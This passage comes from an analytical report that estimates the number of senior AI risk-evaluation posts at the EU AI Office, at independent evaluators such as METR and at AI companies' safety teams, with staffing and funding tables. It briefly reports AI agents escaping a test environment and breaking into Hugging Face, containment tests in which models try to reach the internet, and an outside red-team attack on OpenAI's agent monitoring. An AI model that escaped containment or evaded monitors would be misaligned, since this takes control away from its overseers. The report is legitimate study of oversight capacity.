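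Transformer found several obstacles to filling lower-level posts. Pay is well below what AI companies offer. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, which excludes most of the people who do this work in the United States and Britain. There is also political pressure to balance nationalities, although probably no written rule. European specialists tend to prefer London, Paris or the United States to Brussels.

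The office has also lost staff, including at least two who moved to the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor, joined the Commission early that year and has since left. In a unit of 38, a few such departures can offset months of hiring.

Transformer compared the office with the UK institute, which said that it employed around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. The earlier payroll estimate assumed only 150 people. With 250 people at the same average cost, salaries would take up about two-thirds of the institute's budget instead of 40%. The estimate of 17 senior posts doesn't change, because it is based on the number of technical staff.

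The Commission has responded to these difficulties by defending its current team and asking for more posts. It says it has built the structures and competencies it needs for enforcement. Virkkunen also pointed to help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. But the July call kept the citizenship rule, the standard selection test and the one-year initial contract. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a policy organisation, argues that more money will not be enough unless the Commission also offers competitive pay and secure contracts.

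His argument fits the office's hiring record. The office was well short of its planned 160 people months after the deadline, so a bigger budget for 2027 would not guarantee that new staff start that year. They are somewhat more likely to do so now that the leadership posts are filled and the Commission has a new pool of candidates.

Critics want a much larger team. Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 people across the safety and compliance units, which now have 72. Neither target is funded. The Commission's draft budget for 2028 to 2034 could pay for some growth, but the 2,500 additional technology staff reported in heise online's *Commission calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists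 for the EU* are for EU authorities in general.

### Expertise bought or borrowed

The office gets some of the expertise it can't easily hire from contractors. METR has a technical-assistance contract to support the office's approach and methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. The contract provides only a small part of METR's income. Any posts it supports are at METR, so they belong in the count for independent evaluators. Lawfare notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, so buying more help of this kind would be difficult.

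National governments can also lend staff. The omnibus proposal's cost estimates included five seconded national experts, whose home employers usually keep paying their salaries. These experts work in Brussels but are counted under their home employers.

The office's largest source of outside expertise is the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the office and national authorities on enforcement. The panel first met shortly before the new powers took effect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Members' two-year terms began in June 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*.

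Panel members advise the AI Office from outside. They don't hold jobs there, lead its evaluators or sign off its conclusions. Most presumably keep their main jobs, so any who work as senior evaluators are already counted under their own employers. Including the panel would raise the middle estimate for the office from 7 to 67 without adding any full-time jobs that people could apply for.

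## Posts at independent evaluators

Independent evaluators can employ only as many people as donors and customers will pay for, since no treasury allocation funds their posts and no law requires them. Their staff can test unreleased models only if AI companies give them access. Until about August 2026, they were in what CNBC (2026) called a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry. Then OpenAI and Anthropic, under pressure over incidents involving their own models, promised outsiders more access.

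Andrew Freedman estimates that there are a few dozen independent evaluation organisations worldwide, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). He runs Fathom, a nonprofit that wants governments to license private bodies to check AI companies. Most of the evaluation organisations are nonprofits. METR is the best one to start with because it has a fairly full public record of its staff and finances.

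### How many people METR employs

METR's early job advertisements give a rough starting point. One, for a project to test whether AI systems can do AI research, put METR's technical team at about 12. That advertisement is undated, but METR was recruiting for the project in May 2024. Another undated advertisement, *Technical Recruiter*, put the whole organisation at about 20 people.

By the summer of 2026, METR had around 35 employees, according to a Business Insider report that Business Standard relayed. In October, CNBC cited METR's website in reporting fewer than 50 full-time staff. These figures don't establish that METR grew, because "fewer than 50" could still mean about 35.

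METR's website narrows the range a little. It names 25 technical and 7 operations staff, and lists leadership and policy staff separately. The leadership includes founder and chief executive Beth Barnes, president Chris Painter, and presumably a chief operating officer METR hired in the spring. With one or two policy staff, the total is at least 36. The inferred range is therefore 36 to 49, and 42 is a reasonable middle figure.

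Growth in the technical team is easier to see. If the advertisement for 12 people dates from 2024, the team has doubled in about two years, or a little over 40% a year. That rate starts from a very low base, and it overstates how many newcomers METR took on, because METR moved some of its strongest infrastructure contractors into full-time roles, according to its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June. The report also lists new researchers, some of them straight from doctoral programmes, and new operations and policy staff. Few of these recruits would have been senior evaluators when they joined.

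METR hasn't given a number for its hiring plans. Its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes METR as "currently investing heavily in hiring", and its *Careers* explains the interview process without giving a target. Its standing roster still includes the phrase "pretty unsure about our longer-term hiring plans", but that wording dates from 2023.

A senior share of 40% seems more realistic for METR than the 25% used for government institutes. Unlike the AI Security Institute, METR doesn't recruit scientists and engineers separately, and in such a small organisation many researchers probably design the studies they run. Assuming that 60% of METR's 42 people do evaluation or risk assessment and that 40% of those are senior, METR has about ten senior posts.

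METR's research structure allows a rough check. *Member of Technical Staff*, its general advertisement for researchers, lists four research streams, one of them then paused. If each stream had a lead and one other senior researcher, the total with Barnes and Painter would also be ten.

### What $71m in commitments can pay for

On 14 August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71m in commitments over the previous six months. CNBC compared this with the $13.6m in contributions that METR reported to the US tax authority for 2024. Donors are clearly committing far more money, but METR doesn't have five times as much to spend each year.

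Donors promised the money during the six months, but donors often pay such commitments in instalments over several years. METR's summary of the announcement lists what the money will fund, including incident investigations and studies of AI systems that improve themselves, but gives no period for the spending.

In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED, committed about $38m to Canary. Canary is a joint project between METR and RAND, a large American research nonprofit, to develop and run tests for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was about $17m, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). That is more than all the contributions METR reported for 2024, so at least $3.4m of the grant must have counted towards a different year.

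The number of posts the $71m could fund depends on the cost per person. METR advertises research posts at about $286,000 to $503,000 a year, so an average loaded cost of $450,000 across its whole staff is plausible. At that cost, 42 people come to about $19m a year, which is more than METR's total contributions in 2024. It is also more than the roughly $15m that METR was seeking for its three main lines of work in 2026 (about $5m each), according to its *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November. Much of the new money will probably pay people METR already employs.

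If payroll takes three-quarters of METR's spending, the organisation costs about $25m a year to run, and $71m would last a little under three years. Spread over three years, the money would pay for 39 people, slightly fewer than METR has now. Over five years, it would pay for 24. It would pay for 118 only if it were a single year's budget.

METR will presumably keep raising money elsewhere. Suppose other donors give $13.6m a year, as much as METR received in 2024:

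- With the $71m spread over two years, METR could employ 82 people, which would add about ten senior posts to the present ten.
- Over three years it could employ 62, which would add about five.
- Over five years it could employ 46, which would add one.

The best single guess is five extra budgeted posts. METR may not fill them quickly, because Barnes told Business Insider before the August announcement that METR was short of suitable researchers rather than money.

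More requests for assessments don't necessarily require many more people. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI enlisted two METR employees and a contractor to work on the report on the incident. In October one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published the results of three weeks spent attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents.

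METR published ten assessments of companies' models or safety practices between March and early November 2026. If each took three people three months, the ten would have taken seven or eight people a full year. The *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four companies, surely took more work than that. Even so, a team of 25 has enough people to do this and still build new tests.

### The other evaluators

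There is much less evidence about other organisations. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive the people overseeing them, and Transluce is an AI research nonprofit. CNBC groups both with METR as small third-party evaluators. METR's size is therefore a reasonable rough upper limit for each, but their staff numbers below are assumptions.

SecureBio and Redwood Research do evaluation alongside other work. SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology. Redwood studies the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Much of its research is about preventing this and isn't counted here, but a Redwood researcher who attacks a company's monitoring system and judges what the results imply would be counted.

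RAND's grant is a better guide than its headcount, since most of its researchers don't work on AI. RAND (2024) described its part of Canary as misuse risk, with METR responsible for what AI systems can do on their own. Subtracting METR's $17m from the $38m leaves about $21m for RAND. If 60% of that pays salaries at a loaded cost of $300,000 a year, it funds 42 person-years, which is 14 posts for three years or about eight for five. RAND may have other money for evaluations, in which case these figures are too low.

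The commercial firms vary more in how much of their work counts as evaluation. Irregular is a security company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, so a large share of its technical work probably counts. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. Its methods can help an evaluator find out why a model behaved as it did, but most of its posts are for developing and selling those methods. Anthropic has engaged staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Only the Faculty team doing that work belongs in the estimate.

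Vals AI is a borderline case. It grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40m funding round in August, according to CNBC. It is one of the fastest-growing organisations in the field, but it mainly builds benchmarks for how well models perform tasks in particular industries, such as a bank's paperwork. This is product testing under the definition used earlier, so the low and middle estimates exclude Vals AI. The high estimate assumes that a tenth of its staff test for severe risks.

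The rest of Freedman's few dozen are about 20 organisations, including Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Some will employ one or two senior evaluators of frontier models, and many will employ none.

In the table, the low, middle and high figures combine the bottom, middle and top of each staff range with assumed senior shares of 25%, 40% and 60%.

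| Organisation | Staff | Share doing frontier evaluation | Main source of money | Date | Filled senior posts (low / middle / high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 36–49 (inferred) | 60% | Donations (reported) | October 2026 | 5 / 10 / 18 |
| Apollo Research | 20–40 (assumed) | 60% | Fees and grants (assumed) | Late 2026 | 3 / 7 / 14 |
| Transluce | 10–30 (assumed) | 50% | Donations (inferred) | Late 2026 | 1 / 4 / 9 |
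| SecureBio | 20–40 (assumed) | 30% | Donations (inferred) | Late 2026 | 2 / 4 / 7 |
| Redwood Research | 10–30 (assumed) | 40% | Donations (inferred) | Late 2026 | 1 / 3 / 7 |
| Irregular | 20–60 (assumed) | 50% | Customers and investors (assumed) | Late 2026 | 3 / 8 / 18 |
| RAND, Canary only | 8–14 (inferred) | 100% | Donations (reported) | Grant of October 2024 | 2 / 4 / 8 |
| Goodfire | 30–70 (assumed) | 5% | Investors (assumed) | Late 2026 | 0 / 1 / 2 |
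| Faculty, Anthropic team only | 5–15 (assumed) | 100% | Fees from Anthropic (reported) | September 2026 | 1 / 4 / 9 |
| Vals AI | About 30 (reported) | 0–10% | Investors (reported) | October 2026 | 0 / 0 / 2 |
| About 20 others | Not used | Not used | Mixed (assumed) | Late 2026 | 3 / 8 / 20 |
| **All** | | | | | **21 / 53 / 114** |

The middle total of 53 posts is higher than the 32 for national institutes, but it is less certain. Only the figures for METR and RAND, 14 posts together, are based on reported staff numbers or dollar amounts. The rest, nearly three-quarters of the total, are based on assumed staff sizes. If just Irregular and Apollo published their headcounts, the total could change by ten posts or more.

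### Donations, fees and government contracts

The source of an evaluator's money affects both how long a post lasts and how freely its holder can criticise an AI company.

METR relies on donations. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several pooled funds and the UK's AI Security Institute. With so many donors, METR can probably survive the loss of any one of them. But posts funded by donations depend on continued grants, and METR's current commitments cover perhaps three years.

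AI companies also have no fee to withhold from an evaluator funded by donations, but they still control something it needs. NPR quotes a METR disclosure that working with unreleased models, and using companies' products without paying for all the computing, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR describes the free tokens it receives as significant. If a company stopped supplying them, METR would have to buy them from its own budget, and it could not buy access to an unreleased model.

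In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research called for evaluators to be "fairly compensated for their work", as part of a field modelled on larger, established industries. Financial auditing is an obvious comparison, since audited companies pay their auditors. Because each new model brings new work and new income, an evaluator that charges fees can hire as demand grows instead of waiting for a donor.

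An evaluator of frontier models has only a handful of potential clients, whereas an accountant who loses one client can approach thousands of others. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's article what happens to an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Freedman fears that evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue will start approving whatever they see. He wants government oversight for this reason, though his organisation promotes the licensing scheme that would provide it.

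Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty is an example of this problem. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. A harsh assessment could therefore cost Accenture more than the evaluation fee. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this potential conflict. Anthropic has defended paying by saying the work is important and urgent, and has acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. It thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

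The people doing this work may still have safer jobs than their counterparts at a nonprofit. If Anthropic ended the contract, the evaluation posts would disappear, but Accenture could move the employees to other clients.

Government contracts remove the commercial pressure, though METR gets little of its income from them. An evaluator that relied on them would face the same budget delays and changes of remit as the national institutes. It could also lose freedom to choose its questions, since governments buy advice on the risks their own agencies care about. But a government client with legal powers can sometimes obtain access that the evaluator could not demand itself.

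Even evaluators with independent funding can get too little time to test a model. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release but got four, and it cut the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations that METR staff helped write, notes that at least 20 business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice of a test. Such short projects are hard to staff with permanent employees unless they have research to do in between.

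An evaluator's right to publish doesn't depend only on who funds it either. METR and SecureBio are both nonprofits, but UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has given the six researchers that access and waived its right to block their publications, while SecureBio still needs permission to publish. SecureBio's narrower assignment may explain part of the difference. METR's reputation probably explains some too, because a company that wants METR's name on an assessment has a reason to accept its terms.

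### METR's ties to the companies it assesses

Critics of METR's independence can cite its own disclosures. METR works from Constellation, a shared research centre in Berkeley that also hosts staff from AI companies. Some METR staff and collaborators on one project had close personal relationships with people at those companies. Barnes previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Tom Cunningham, a senior economist who joined METR in 2025, came from OpenAI. METR's staff may therefore be judging the work of friends and former colleagues, though none of this shows that METR has softened a finding.

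METR has several rules to limit these conflicts:

- It takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments.
- It can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction.
- It tries to reduce conflicts where it can and discloses the remaining ones in the reports concerned.
- When it assigns people to a project, it weighs "required skills and potential bias", under a policy that NPR describes as recent.

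METR's rules on money are strict and fairly easy to check, but its staffing rule leaves much more to judgment. METR may give a project to someone with a personal connection if nobody else has the skills, which is likely to happen regularly with 25 technical staff. Readers can give a finding less weight when a connection is disclosed, but they can't know how much less.

Evaluators also benefit from some contact with company staff, who know where the problems are, but this contact may be fragile. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

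Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on AI evaluations for the government, doubts that such a specialised field can avoid such ties. He told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. A ban on anyone who had worked for an AI company would make METR look more independent, but it would also have excluded its founder.

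## Posts on AI companies' own risk-evaluation teams

AI companies largely decide for themselves how many people assess their models. The biggest developers have each written a safety framework that sets out which dangers the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework creates work for the company's preparedness team, but the company can rewrite the framework or reorganise the team. OpenAI began doing both in the summer of 2026.

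### How a safety framework creates work

A framework starts with a capability threshold. OpenAI places a model at Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Someone then has to find out whether each new model meets that threshold. By August 2026, OpenAI thought GPT-6 Astra might meet it. After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that it did. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at Critical, and that rating meant it needed stronger safeguards.

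A conclusion about one model's risks doesn't automatically apply to a stronger one. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to Mythos Preview. Writing each conclusion also takes skill. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which METR thought was little evidence of the overall risk because of the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions. Avoiding such problems takes someone who can design a study and argue from it, which is senior work under the definition used here.

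This work can delay a product's release. Before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its testers got a worrying result and, after extensive analysis, still weren't sure the model was safe. The company delayed the release by ten days, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya.

OpenAI also now makes more decisions about each model. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model passes through three stages: research in an isolated environment, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to outsiders. Each move to the next stage requires a safety review, so a released model goes through at least two. The Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

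Neither body adds many posts. The board members, like the chair of the UK institute, are too far from the testing to count. The advisory group consists of OpenAI staff, most of whom presumably have another job at the company.

### The Head of Preparedness post

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023 under Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor. In July 2024 it moved him to a role in AI reasoning without a public announcement. Fortune (2025) described AI safety as a related part of his new job. A former senior employee told the newsletter Obsolete that Madry had been the only person in a safety-focused role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all".

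Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, while Tejal Patwardhan, a 2020 Harvard graduate, managed the team from day to day. After years in management, Candela stepped down in spring 2025 to become an intern on an OpenAI healthcare team. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group handled all governance. Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group and was in charge of deciding which safeguards were necessary.

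The post of Head of Preparedness then seems to have been empty for about ten months. OpenAI advertised it in December 2025 at a salary of $555,000. Little more than a month later, on 3 February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Dylan Scandinaro would fill the post (Tang 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). Most of the gap therefore came before OpenAI advertised the job.

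Scandinaro had spent nine months at Anthropic, where he was listed on a safety team. Mint's *'Things to move fast'* reports that he was previously a product manager at Google DeepMind, where he worked on synthetic training data, and that he had also worked at Palantir and Unity. Altman called him "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere" despite his short career in evaluation. Madry came from academic research and Candela from management. As might be expected in such a young occupation, none of the three had spent years as an evaluator before taking the top evaluation job at OpenAI.

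Scandinaro ran the whole programme for about six months. In early July Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving. The company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety, and made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July.

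OpenAI denies this. In *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), a spokesperson said that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. In both accounts, separate senior people are now responsible for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Nobody appears to have lost a job because of the change. Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026) reports that Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI but moved to work on the risks of AI systems that improve themselves.

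Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the restructuring as a way to integrate safety more deeply with research and model development, CTech reported in *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Evaluators who work closely with developers may well learn about new capabilities earlier. But a team split by subject can miss dangers that cross subjects, such as a model using its hacking skills to escape a test, so someone above the subject leads has to combine the evidence.

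The split may have increased the number of senior posts, because each subject lead meets the definition, but it did not increase the number of people responsible for the overall conclusion. At OpenAI these are probably Jain, Glaese and the chair of the Safety Advisory Group. They are the most likely to approve the evaluators' risk conclusions or send them back, though someone else may make the final decision to release a model. A person who prepares specifically for such a post is aiming at about three jobs in a company of thousands, and OpenAI redefined at least two of them in a single month.

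### How many people each company employs

The size of a safety department is a poor guide to the size of its evaluation team. OpenAI's Head of Preparedness was to lead a "small, high-impact team" within Safety Systems, a department that also builds safeguards and works on how models behave. Figures for safety staff in general are even less useful. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. That group was much broader than the Preparedness team, so the claim can't be used to estimate how many evaluators OpenAI had or how many of them quit.

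**OpenAI.** The company's structure gives a better starting point. Its spokesperson named three risk areas with their own research leaders. At least two other kinds of work also belong in the count:

- Alignment evaluations, which test whether a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend.
- Safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

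That makes five groups, whose sizes have to be assumed. The sizes of two other teams are a rough guide. OpenAI's mission alignment team, which did not evaluate models, had seven employees when the company dissolved it, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had 11 people in December 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal item in the newsletter Ben's Bites. OpenAI would have 20 staff doing evaluation or risk assessment if each group had four people, 35 if each had seven, and 55 if each had 11.

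**Anthropic.** The Frontier Red Team, the centre of Anthropic's evaluation work, stress-tests models to find the full extent of their capabilities. Logan Graham has led it since November 2022. In a CV submitted to the US Congress, Graham (2025) described himself as the senior lead for "evaluating and enhancing" advanced capabilities, so some of the team's work may fall outside this report's count of evaluation jobs. OpenAI, by contrast, had three heads of preparedness in less than three years.

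The red team had a reported 11 people in December 2024. If it has grown by 40% a year since then, about the same rate as METR's technical team, it now has 22. Growth of 20% a year would give 16, and doubling every year would give 44. All three growth rates are assumptions for the red team.

Anthropic staff outside the red team also assess risk. Anthropic says its alignment team works both to understand the risks of models and to make future models safer, but only the first counts here. Some safeguards staff test whether attackers can get past a model's protections, and someone must write the company's risk reports. The assumption here is that 5 to 20 people do this work, with 10 as the middle figure. The total for Anthropic is then 21 to 64, with a middle estimate of 32.

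**Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI** (also called SpaceXAI) have all published safety frameworks, so each needs someone to set or interpret thresholds, someone to run the tests, and someone to approve the conclusion. Their staff numbers below are assumptions, not calculations from reported figures. Google DeepMind's range is close to those of OpenAI and Anthropic because it also develops frontier models and tests them for several kinds of severe risk. The figures for Meta and xAI are lower, on the assumption that they build fewer of their own tests. If either has a larger team than assumed, the total is too low.

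The table assumes a quarter of these people are senior in the low case, a third in the middle case and half in the high case. The middle share is between the 25% used for national institutes and the 40% used for independent evaluators. Company teams are small, and even a research engineer may be responsible for the validity of an evaluation, which raises the senior share. But companies also employ engineers to run tests that others designed, which lowers it.

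| Company | Evaluation and risk-assessment staff (low / middle / high) | Basis for the staff figure | Filled senior posts (low / middle / high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 / 35 / 55 | Inferred from five areas of work and assumed group sizes | 5 / 12 / 28 |
| Anthropic | 21 / 32 / 64 | Inferred from 11 red-team staff in 2024, with assumed growth and an assumed addition | 5 / 11 / 32 |
| Google DeepMind | 15 / 30 / 60 | Assumed | 4 / 10 / 30 |
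| Meta | 5 / 12 / 30 | Assumed | 1 / 4 / 15 |
| xAI | 1 / 4 / 10 | Assumed | 0 / 1 / 5 |
| **All** | **62 / 113 / 219** | | **15 / 38 / 110** |

OpenAI's low figure of five is close to a minimum. Jain and the three research leaders account for four posts, and the safety cases programme had two leaders until October 2026, so it should have at least one now. The high figures are much less plausible, because a total of 110 would require all five companies to have large teams in which half the people are senior.

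The middle estimate is 38 posts at companies, compared with 32 at national institutes and 53 at independent evaluators. Companies' heavy spending on AI doesn't imply a much higher figure, because most of the money goes on building and running models, and a company needs only one overall conclusion about each model, however many people use it. Other developers, including Amazon, Microsoft and the leading Chinese companies, may employ a few more senior evaluators who are not in the table.

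### What adds posts

Faster releases should mean more work for these teams. In a July memo quoted by PYMNTS, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter. He concluded that coordinating safety work was harder than ever.

More models don't necessarily lead to more evaluators, however. Suppose a team spends 12 weeks on each model and the company releases four a year, so the team is almost always busy. If releases double to eight, the company can hire a second team or give the first team six weeks per model. OpenAI seems to have done something like the latter before, since the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that it had cut safety testing from months to days. OpenAI told Obsolete that its practices were still rigorous and suggested that such descriptions were unfair.

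Releases may not keep speeding up either. By November 2026 OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and had paused some internal training, and it acknowledged that its new safety requirements slowed releases. Each model now needs more evidence, but there may be fewer models, so staffing could rise or fall.

The incidents of summer 2026 created more definite demand. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced safety cases and began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also tests how easily a monitor can spot unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. People have to design those tests and decide how much evidence is enough. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also revising the Preparedness Framework, which requires people who understand both the thresholds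 and the tests.

Much of the response doesn't require new staff, though. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin. OpenAI tests its containment with teams of its strongest models, which continuously try to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Somebody senior still has to set up these attacks and interpret the results, but one person can oversee far more attempts than a human red team could make. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes outside assessors who will work inside OpenAI under agreements signed in November, but they belong in the count of independent evaluators.

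The estimate excludes the roughly 150 product engineers Anthropic moved to security, reliability and privacy work. They were already employees, and most of their new work protects the company's systems and users' data. A few may build infrastructure for evaluations, which would help the evaluators without adding a senior post. Counting all 150 would greatly inflate the figures, because they number almost five times the middle estimate of Anthropic's whole evaluation staff.

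### What removes posts

Reorganisations have changed titles more often than they have eliminated jobs. In spring 2025, OpenAI described its preparedness work as spread across several teams. It hired someone to lead a team in early 2026, then divided the work by subject again that summer. Counting the members of a team called Preparedness would have given quite different totals at those three times, even if the same people had done the same work throughout.

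Departures can distort the count more. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several people who left OpenAI's safety and alignment teams that summer, but not all of them held evaluation posts. Heidecke did, because he ran the department responsible for preparedness. Agarwal probably did too, as chair of the Safety Advisory Group, but that post rotates every year and she may have handed it on before she left in July. Chloé Bakalar's role as head of ethics and Joshua Achiam's as chief futurist do not qualify them for the count.

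The three employees OpenAI dismissed around the start of October also worked on safety. Jasmine Wang had co-led the safety cases programme and clearly held a senior post. Mikita Balesni worked on alignment evaluations. Tomek Korbak studied how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, and he was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni's and Korbak's jobs may have been senior, but the descriptions aren't enough to tell.

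In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that the company had dismissed people for conduct it had treated as normal a month earlier, so their former colleagues no longer knew what was allowed. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations on openness and outside research, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Whoever is right about the dismissals, the remaining evaluators have reason to be more careful about whom they talk to, even though their work partly depends on outside experts.

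David Robinson resigned at about the same time. He had led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). His post is borderline. It counts if he decided what the evidence supported, but not if he only wrote up conclusions that others had reached. Robinson wrote that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach guaranteed periodic failures. He thinks the industry should turn to safety experts from fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. If companies took that advice, some senior posts would go to people with no background in AI evaluation.

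From July to early October, OpenAI lost between two and six people from an estimated dozen senior evaluation posts, or a sixth to a half. Elsewhere, the estimates put turnover at 15% to 20% a year. Multiplying OpenAI's three-month figure by four would not give a reliable annual rate, because the summer was exceptional and OpenAI may not be typical. Not every departure creates a vacancy that outsiders can apply for, either. When Heidecke left, OpenAI gave his job to Jain, who already led safety teams there.

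When OpenAI recruited from outside, it often hired people from other organisations included in this count. Scandinaro came from Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research.

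## Laws and company commitments that call for outside evaluation

AI companies also create work for evaluators they don't employ. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company and give them nearly the same access to its internal systems as employees. On 12 September Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The pledges led to work only when the companies agreed terms with particular organisations, and those terms differ considerably.

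### METR's team at Anthropic

Reuters reported that by mid-October six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to UA.News, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. It compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison is only partly right, because a bank can't choose its regulator or remove its inspectors.

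The main disagreement was over publication. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders published because they feared leaking trade secrets. A detail about how a company trains its models can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Anthropic eventually gave up any veto over METR's findings but kept the right to make narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

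Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrowly scoped investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can make redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly | None |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

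The tiers create both temporary and ongoing work. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and can move on when it finishes. A team with standing access, like METR's, needs people for as long as the access lasts. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the review, and it is in talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

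Whether a promise leads to hiring also depends on who pays for the evaluation. Anthropic funds Faculty's work, so Faculty can recruit for it. METR takes no such payment. According to CNBC, Anthropic said it was in talks with METR and other nonprofits that planned to pilot elements of embedded evaluation with their own money. Anthropic's invitation therefore added to METR's work without funding new staff.

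### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi sets out what each will do:

- Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training gave models a reason to work against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.
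- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two sides agreeing its scope.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Both sides intend to follow this with about eight weeks of further work in early 2027.
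- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models, so most of this work falls outside the definition of evaluation used in the count.
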